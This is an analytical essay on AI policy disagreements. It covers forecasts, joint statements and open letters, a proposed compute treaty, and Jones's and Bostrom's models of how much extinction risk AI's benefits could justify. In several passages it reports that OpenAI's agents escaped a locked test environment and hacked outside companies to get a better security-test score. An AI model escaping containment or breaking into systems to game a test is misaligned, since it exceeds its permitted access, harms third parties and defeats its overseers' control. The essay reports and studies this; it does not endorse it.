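The remaining disagreement is large. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think a shortage of real-world data and experience would still hold up AI that improves itself, whereas *AI 2027* predicts an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't even seem particularly hard. The other side agrees for weaker systems, but expects control to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people. If that is right,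 the audits and reports that both sides support may be nowhere near enough.

### How the joint forecasts have held up

Eleven months after the essay appeared, some of its forecasts look too cautious. The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match expert humans on existing tests of ability, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve and AI at first could not. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 0.5% around its release in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. The forecast for this test has come true early if the higher score counts, and is well on its way if only the lower one does.

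The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The forecast now looks much less likely to be right, although OpenAI warns that some of the results could contain errors, and mathematics done at a company's request may not count as independent science.

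A third expectation was that AI would mostly remain a tool and would not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test.

Other forecasts can't be checked yet. All the authors said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035, all two to four years later than in April. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast earlier and now expects an intelligence explosion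 in 2027, so this part of the agreement may no longer hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that rapid progress in capability doesn't refute them, because they claim that its effects on society will be slow. But they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

The policies have held up better than the forecasts. Eight months before the agents escaped, the essay recommended treating every AI as possibly misaligned and making companies disclose incidents quickly. The escape is a good reason to do both, though neither recommendation depended on predicting it.

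### Agreement without a shared theory

The joint essay is an example of what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. People who share no moral theory can still agree that cars should drive slowly past a school. One resident wants to protect children, another can't stand the noise, and a third thinks drivers have no right to endanger others. If they tried to settle which reason was correct, they might never put up a speed limit sign.

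Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in well-functioning legal systems often agree on the result in a particular case and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. He considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect.

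Stix and Maas applied the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. They were concerned about a split between researchers who worry about existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful AI. They argue that such an agreement makes sense when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups could support limits on AI that manipulates people. One group might fear that companies will exploit their customers, while the other might fear that a future government will use AI to make its values permanent.

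They also argue that divided experts have less influence. In 2003 a public quarrel between two prominent scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set common standards for experiments on recombinant DNA. Three historical cases, including the missile treaty, can't establish a general rule, but politicians plausibly find it easier to ignore experts who are attacking each other.

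Such agreements can also break down easily. Suppose both groups support caution about publishing AI research, one to prevent abuse of vulnerable people and the other to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. If a company then keeps its next model completely secret, the second group may be pleased, while the first may object that nobody outside the company can check the model for bias. Stix and Maas also warn that settling quickly on one policy can cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer a different one.

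The RAND Corporation's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) starts with goals instead of particular measures. It argues that humanity needs two things before it can realise the benefits of AI: a way for people and AI to coexist that leaves people with meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible.

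Yuan (2026), who introduced the paper to Chinese readers for a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, was most struck by its suggestion that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding "futures where their capacity for ...". The suggestion is probably true, and it could help to start negotiations. But an American who thinks his country can protect its self-determination only by winning the AI race could also agree with the suggestion, and many people in China would fear an American victory.

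### Signing the same statement

In the best-known agreement of this kind, hundreds of prominent people declared in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement they signed contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the risk at 0.5% can sign it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

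In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released "We Must Act Now", an 88-word statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's effects on the economy (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Its supporters include both Bengio and LeCun (The Next Web, *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*), although LeCun thinks the risk of extinction is effectively zero. Both could sign because the statement is about the economy and claims only that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years.

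Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, compared the situation to "driving in the fog" in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Fortune* report on the statement. A driver in fog turns on the headlights because he can't rule out a stopped car ahead, even if he doesn't believe one is there, and because doing so takes almost no effort. The economic equivalent of headlights is less clear. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) observes that everyone agrees AI matters enormously for the economy, but people don't agree on what society should do about it.

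Two weeks later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

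*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), saved by a GitHub user on the letter's first day, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. One estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, is that the signatories made up about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The letter had been public for only a few hours, so employees who hadn't signed it did not necessarily disagree with it.

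The forecasts of the letter's signatories vary widely. Marcus Williams puts the chance of extinction at 70% within three years if nobody intervenes, while Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects comments showing that the signatories also want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity has to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. Another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promises to fight any permanent pause.

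People with different forecasts can all want the tools, because building them requires much less sacrifice than using them. The signatories agreed on something like the research programme in the three-measure example and left the halt for later. Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many signed. The organisers also chose the word "pace" over "pause" and didn't spell out that the danger includes extinction.

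### What vague wording can hide

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes two kinds of incompletely theorized agreement. People can agree on particular practices without a common theory, as the residents near the school do, or they can agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", without agreeing on what it requires. Abstract phrases help countries write constitutions, but according to the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), they can conceal serious disagreement about particular cases.

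The 2023 statement is an abstract agreement. "Global priority" could mean the $10 billion research programme or a worldwide halt, and the signatories never had to choose. Stix and Maas consider such agreement the worst outcome, because people stop arguing about their differences without getting a policy. They recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests, rather than on a principle such as "responsible AI development".

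"Pacing the Frontier" is more specific, but Nate Soares of MIRI finds much of it evasive. For example, the signatories want time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspects that the public will take this to mean AI agents that break into other companies' computers, while some signatories are thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz replies that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and that this was the right choice because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures, and politicians can be shown later that modest measures aren't enough.

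That strategy has a drawback, because people can use the same words to demand different things. In July, the signatories wanted to be able to pace the frontier if it became necessary. By September, the state lawmakers were calling on AI companies to work together right away, and they described coordinated efforts to pace the frontier as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Ball could reasonably say that he never agreed to the lawmakers' version.

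The joint essay names more specific measures, and both sides want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems. But the essay also leaves open the hardest question, which is what should happen if a system fails. An auditor who can only publish a report imposes little cost on a company, while one who can block a release might cost it billions. Narayanan and Kapoor might well accept auditors who can only publish reports but reject giving them the power to block releases.

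### When the measure is expensive

People with different forecasts agree least about a worldwide halt. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many, so the ban would rule out training runs even at the scale of older models. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI.

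MIRI admits that this would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. It accepts all of this because it considers even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. It points out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

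Soares makes a similar argument about a bridge. If engineers disagreed about whether it had a 10% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. But closing a bridge usually does little harm, since drivers can take another route. The comparison shows that 10% is a very high risk, which hardly anyone disputes. Whether a halt is worth $30 trillion also depends on how well it would work, which the comparison doesn't address.

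On the table's figures, the halt would be worth $68 trillion to someone who puts the risk at 10%, so they should support it. If they thought it would remove only 4% of the risk, it would be worth less than $14 trillion, and they should oppose it. MIRI knows that effectiveness is the weak point. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. MIRI therefore insists on a global treaty, although it concedes that the political will for one doesn't exist.

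Expensive measures can still attract broad support. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. MIRI hopes to win over people who aren't worried about misaligned AI but fear mass unemployment or war. They would count other benefits of a halt, which could justify one at a lower probability of catastrophe.

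Narayanan and Kapoor consider agreement on policy more important than agreement on beliefs. They would start with the relatively easy measures, though they expect even these to be a huge challenge in practice. If governments can't manage them, Narayanan and Kapoor see little hope for more radical ones. Whether slowing down would be wise is a separate dispute.

### Reasons to reject the urgency

Some people don't accept that anything about catastrophic AI is urgent. Stix and Maas concede that they assume the matter is urgent and that others may disagree. Someone who thinks the published estimates are hugely inflated might put the risk at 0.01%, which would make the $10 billion research programme worth only $3.4 billion to her. She might still support it if it had enough other benefits, such as reducing ordinary crime, but she would have no particular reason to hurry.

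Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason for doubting that the pace of research is an emergency. They argue that AI causes harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Companies, regulators and users have many chances to step in between the arrival of a new capability and its effects on society, so it matters less how quickly the capability arrives. This describes most technologies well, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies while still in testing. Giving the agents tools and computers could count as deployment, but then deployment starts inside the laboratory, before most regulators and users can step in.

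Others accept that the risk is high but think nobody can stop their rivals. Axios describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but it gains by going faster whatever the others do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the July break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, but OpenAI can't make its competitors do the same.

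One reader of Mowshowitz's post expects the employees' letter to fail for a similar reason. The US government doesn't want to hand control of a key military technology to international bodies, and physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence even though they had built them. If the reader is right, a halt would remove almost none of the risk. If it removed less than about 0.9%, it wouldn't be worth its $30 trillion cost even if catastrophe were otherwise certain.

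The letter's supporters argue, with good reason, that rivals may be unstoppable only because the tools to check whether they are keeping an agreement don't exist yet. No government will slow down because of a promise it can't check. If everyone therefore decides that building these tools is pointless, nobody will find out whether an agreement was possible. The tools might still fail, but the sacrifice involved in trying is much closer to that of the research programme than to that of the halt.

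Someone who is convinced that nobody can slow AI down may still think preparation is urgent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, so that the country avoids disaster whatever course AGI takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace. Supporters of a treaty could easily accept making the industry more resilient, but the countermeasures might make a treaty harder to get, since the countries that would have to sign it could see them as a threat.

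## How much risk could the possible benefits justify?

The halt in the previous section cost $30 trillion in forgone benefits, but that figure was only an example. If AI could make people many times richer, or let them live for centuries, the loss from giving it up might be far larger. A government could then reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe to get those benefits, and economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much.

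### Extra income

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Jones asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop it. In the simplest model of the 2023 working-paper version, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives, the higher income lasts forever. Jones says he made up the 1% and chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt, since American incomes have grown by only about 2% a year.

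To compare money with lives, he starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, that is about $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With a 1% chance of extinction, another year of AI therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and adds 10%, so it is worth the risk. If the chance of extinction were 2% a year, the cost would be 12%, and people should stop at once.

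At a risk of 1% a year, they should still stop eventually. As people get richer, extra money does them less good and they have more to lose by dying, so the same risk becomes harder to justify. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number called γ (gamma).

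| γ | How much good each doubling of income does | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As much as the doubling before | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the doubling before | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If γ is 1, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, they should stop using advanced AI before their incomes have doubled. Nobody knows the right value of γ for changes this large, because nobody has had to weigh a 55-fold rise in income against a risk of human extinction.

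### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and adopting it exposes everyone to the whole risk of extinction immediately. If they survive, incomes grow by 10% a year instead of 2%, or become infinite at once. AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

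| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even infinite income justifies only about a 7% risk of death. In Jones's units, a year of life at today's income is worth 6, and no income can raise that above 7. Someone who gambles for infinite income risks losing 6 to gain 1, so a chance of death above one in seven can't be worth it. Incomes would also have grown without AI, which halves the limit to about 7%.

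Longer lives don't lose their value in this way, because each extra year is another year worth at least 6. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year, and the 1% death rate makes a person another 1% less likely to be alive each year. A steady benefit is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its yearly value. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015 ≈ 67 times. Since 75% of 67 is 50, people could accept a 25% risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives, even if their incomes never rose. Jones describes longer lives and existential risk as "in the same units", since both are about whether people are alive.

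A person who puts the risk at 10%, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, should therefore reject AI that raises only income if γ is 2 or more. She should accept it if it also doubles life expectancy and her only alternative is never to use AI.

But people are rarely limited to those two options. A patient who would accept a 29% chance of dying in an operation would still prefer a surgeon who could reduce it to 5%. Jones notes that delay or investment in safety might lower the risk, and in 2025 he published a separate model of how much to spend on safety. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, by Tom Houlden, adds pauses to Jones's model. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is sometimes the best choice. All these calculations assume that society can make one decision for everybody, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma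 Model* calls "a big if".

Growiec and Prettner also compare growth with extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which reviews scenarios from human extinction to an end of scarcity. They find that in some cases a person weighing growth against the risk of extinction would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his argument mainly on the prospect of longer life. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading because a person who refuses to play is safe.

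Bostrom's calculations use a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In practice he considers people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which in rich countries is roughly 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that death rate for ever would live about 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average.

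If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%.

If better lives make each year after the launch worth twice as much as a year now, the limits rise further, to 98.6% and 66.7%.

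The 97% figure is calculated correctly, but it depends on a comparison between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom presents it only as a first step, and the rest of his paper is about how long to wait.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of an immediate launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If the launch happens after t years, Bostrom calculates the years a person can expect as

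E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The left-hand part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The rest is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years she would gain. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. When the risk is 19%, another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points. But the person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and a launch would have had an 81% chance of saving her. The chance of dying first therefore lowers her chance of being saved by 0.81 × 2.5%, or about two percentage points, so she gains nothing by waiting longer.

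The table shows some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
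| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives 31.4. The 14.3 is probably a copying mistake, since it repeats the number for an 80% risk.

The longest delays come when the risk is high and safety research makes slow progress. Fast research shortens the wait, and if research achieves nothing, waiting only loses time. This is why an immediate launch can be the best option in the top row, even with a 95% chance of killing everyone. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years averages 70 years, more than the 40 people would expect without a launch.

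Most people would refuse that gamble, and one reason is that they care less about years in the distant future. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. If safety never improves, the highest acceptable risk then drops from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a delay of 29 years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises only from 9.4 years to 11.3.

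Bostrom also considers the case where life after the launch is twice as good as life now. With the same discounting, the delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, because every year of waiting postpones the better life. People may also value their next ten years more than ten years added to the end of a very long life. Accounting for this with a typical value from health economics raises the delay to 8.4 years.

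Someone with that value would still be remarkably willing to gamble. They would accept up to a 40% chance of dying immediately in exchange for a chance to double their remaining years, after discounting. Bostrom says that few people would toss a coin between doubling the rest of their life and dying immediately. If real people are much more cautious about their own lives than he assumes, they should want longer delays than he calculates.

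### When to pause, and how pauses go wrong

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after someone has built a system that is ready for use, because they can then study the system and use it in their research. He expects progress to slow later, as they run out of easy problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

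The plan to build a superintelligence and then pause before deploying it depends on researchers being able to study the system safely during the pause. But OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test in July 2026. If a superintelligence could do the same, much of the danger would begin when someone builds it, so a pause afterwards might come too late. The plan also needs companies to stop when being first is most valuable.

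Bostrom doesn't claim that his models justify any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it.

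Bostrom thinks some pauses are less likely to go wrong than others. A company with a clear lead could use it to take extra precautions, and the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he says today's leads last a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would bring more bureaucracy and perhaps more military control. A worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. That would reduce the danger of secret programmes if enforcement worked, but increase the danger that the ban becomes permanent. He sees more promise in the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

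These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these problems is. He also doesn't compare them with similar problems with going fast, such as an arms race or a launch by a company that has ignored its own safety tests.

### Does everything depend on longer lives?

Someone who doubts that superintelligence could stop people ageing has little reason to accept Bostrom's higher figures for acceptable risk. The table shows the highest acceptable risk when the choice is between launching now and never launching, if a year of life after the launch is no better than a year now. In two rows, aligned superintelligence has only a one in ten chance of extending life at all.

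| What people gain if the launch goes well | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 44% |
| A one in ten chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% | 7% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% | 15% |
| 40 years, as before | 0% | 0% |

Without discounting, the possible 1,400 years largely determine the result even when they are unlikely. With discounting, doubt about them reduces the acceptable risk from 44% to 7%. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could therefore accept or reject a launch depending on how likely a cure for ageing is and how much she cares about living for centuries. The surveys in this field hardly cover either factor.

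The number of years people expect to gain also affects how long they should wait. If the risk from launching is 50% now and falls by 10% a year, people who expect to gain 1,400 years should wait 9.4 years. Those who expect to gain only 60 should wait nearly 20 years, by which time the risk will have fallen to 6%.

Another objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence, thanks to ordinary medical research or less powerful AI. Bostrom agrees that this would be a reason to wait. He writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would involve less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. He regards such a breakthrough as more plausible if AGI is several decades away. But he never estimates its probability, and he assumes in his main tables that it won't happen, so the tables probably favour early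 launches too much.

Some people think that 70 or so years of life is enough. Bostrom suspects they are thinking of old age as it is now, with its illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it can't show how much anyone would value their 900th year.

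### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

Some people would benefit more than others from an early launch. Bostrom points out that old and seriously ill people may die during a delay that a healthy 20-year-old would hardly notice. People whose lives are bad also have less to lose and more to gain. He thinks a government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, should accept an earlier launch. Jones similarly expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for a higher income.

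This assumes that the benefits reach them. Suppose only a tenth of the world's population could get the treatment that lets people live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, but the other nine-tenths would face that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom discusses how the right date differs between people, but sets aside most questions about who would get the benefits.

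In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. He says that Bostrom has influenced his views on AI as much as almost anyone, and that he was shocked to see Bostrom argue for what looked like acceleration. He objects that Bostrom's calculations measure people's well-being and ignore most of their other preferences. He guesses that most people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Neither he nor Bostrom cites a survey on what people would accept.

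Häggström's strongest complaint is that a company launching superintelligence would decide for everyone without their consent, whereas a patient chooses whether to have an operation. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and the omission matters because the comparison with surgery makes the launch sound like something the people affected have chosen.

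A majority vote wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent. If most people voted to wait, some people who preferred to take the risk would die during a delay they hadn't consented to. But waiting leaves people with a danger they already face, while launching advanced AI exposes them to a new one that other people created. Medicine and law usually require consent before someone is exposed to a new danger.

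Häggström also suspects that Bostrom can make a provocative recommendation and then retreat by saying he was only following the person-affecting view to its conclusion. Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that he doesn't think this view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it helps to study the parts separately. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that finding the best date would mean taking other important factors into account. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but a minister who read only that a high chance of catastrophe is "often worth accepting" could easily miss how much this conclusion depends on the paper's focus on "existing" people, which is stated in its subtitle.

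### What changes if future generations count?

A person-affecting calculation treats a 19% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 19% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. But if 19% of people died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Jones makes the same simplification and acknowledges that many people instinctively treat the two cases differently, which could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

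Bostrom's earlier work is the best-known source for the opposite approach. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in technological progress could be worthwhile if it made humanity's survival more likely, because the people who might live in future vastly outnumber those alive now. In reply to critics of the new paper, he has said that governments don't behave as if they believed this. They spend much more on today's citizens than on protecting future ones, and often leave future taxpayers with the debt. But a government can care less about future people than about current ones and still care whether humanity survives.

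For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, waiting is still risky, because something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity before superintelligence can help prevent it. Let h be the yearly chance of that, and let r be the proportional rate at which waiting reduces the risk from AI each year. If a successful launch would remove the other danger, this person should want to launch once the risk from AI has fallen to h/(h + r). Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) is based on the same trade-off.

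The table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. In one row, people alive now are willing to give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy to make the launch safer.

| What counts | Delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people alive now | 9.4 years | 19% |
| The same, but they give up a tenth of it for safety | 20 years | 6% |
| Survival of humanity, with other dangers at 1% a year | 17 years | 9% |
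| Survival of humanity, with other dangers at 0.1% a year | 38 years | 0.9% |

Even a modest concern for future people makes a large difference. People alive now could cut the risk of extinction by two-thirds by giving up a tenth of their life expectancy. Most people also want their children and grandchildren to have good lives, which gives them another reason to do so. Bostrom replies that younger people also care about their parents and grandparents, who need an early launch, so he expects these concerns roughly to cancel out. That may be right among people alive now, but concern for grandparents doesn't offset concern for people who will be born much later, such as in 2150.

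At current death rates, about 61% of people alive today would die during the longest delay, which is 38 years. Someone who counts only existing people would see those deaths as a catastrophe that superintelligence might have prevented, but an 18-percentage-point difference in the chance of extinction matters far more if thousands of future generations count equally.

Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the risk worth accepting. Jones's calculations include people not yet born, but discount their welfare. If AI brings only higher incomes, reducing the discount rate towards zero pushes the acceptable risk towards zero too, because the future that could be lost counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all future generations would live longer as well.

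That result comes partly from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would then accept a risk of up to 50%. But this again assumes that the choice is between now and never. If a 20-year delay would cut the risk from 50% to 6%, she should wait, since 20 years is a tiny part of the future she wants to protect.

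Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worries that selfish people would accept a higher risk, so spreading better safety techniques may not always make us safer. In Bostrom's model, for example, suppose a discovery cuts the risk of extinction from launching AI immediately from 50% to 19%. People who care only about their own life expectancy would then launch at once, accepting the 19% risk, instead of waiting 9.4 years.

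### Could faster growth make us safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth* argues that faster economic growth can improve humanity's chances in the long run, whereas the discussion so far has treated going faster as more dangerous. He later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. As Bostrom summarises the 2020 paper, we may live in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy us but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would get us through this period sooner, because people want to spend more on safety as they get richer. Jones gives the same reason for this, which is that another dollar does richer people less good, while their lives are worth more to them.

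An invented example shows how much the speed of growth could matter. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of development that takes 100 years and has a 0.2% chance of extinction each year. The total risk is about 18%. If growth is twice as fast, the stage takes 50 years and the total risk falls to about 10%. But if doubling the speed also doubles the yearly risk, the total is still about 18%.

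The argument works best for dangers that build up over time, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes from launching superintelligence, so launching sooner doesn't reduce it, and increases it if safety research needs years that money can't replace. Faster growth could still help if it paid for more of that research before the launch, but growth that comes from a race to build superintelligence also brings the launch closer.

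## When does it pay to wait for more evidence?

The delays in Bostrom's model help because safety research lowers the risk while people wait. Waiting can also help people find out how large the risk was all along. They can then go ahead a little late if AI turns out to be safe, or stop if it turns out to be dangerous. They lose that choice if they go ahead at once and can't turn back.

### Choices that nobody can undo

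The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed the complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. They showed that a wild area has extra value if building on it is irreversible and people will later learn more about what the area is worth.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting with the example of a forest that its owner could turn into farmland. If she keeps the forest now, she can still clear it next year, but she can't get it back once she has cleared it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the farm is worth 100, and the forest is equally likely to be worth 160 or 20, depending on whether its plants are useful in medicine. The forest is worth 90 on average, so if she has to choose today, she should clear it. But if waiting costs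 her nothing and she will know the forest's value next year, she can keep it if it is worth 160 and clear it if it is worth 20. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 130. The option value is the difference between this and the 100 she would get by clearing the forest today, which is 30.

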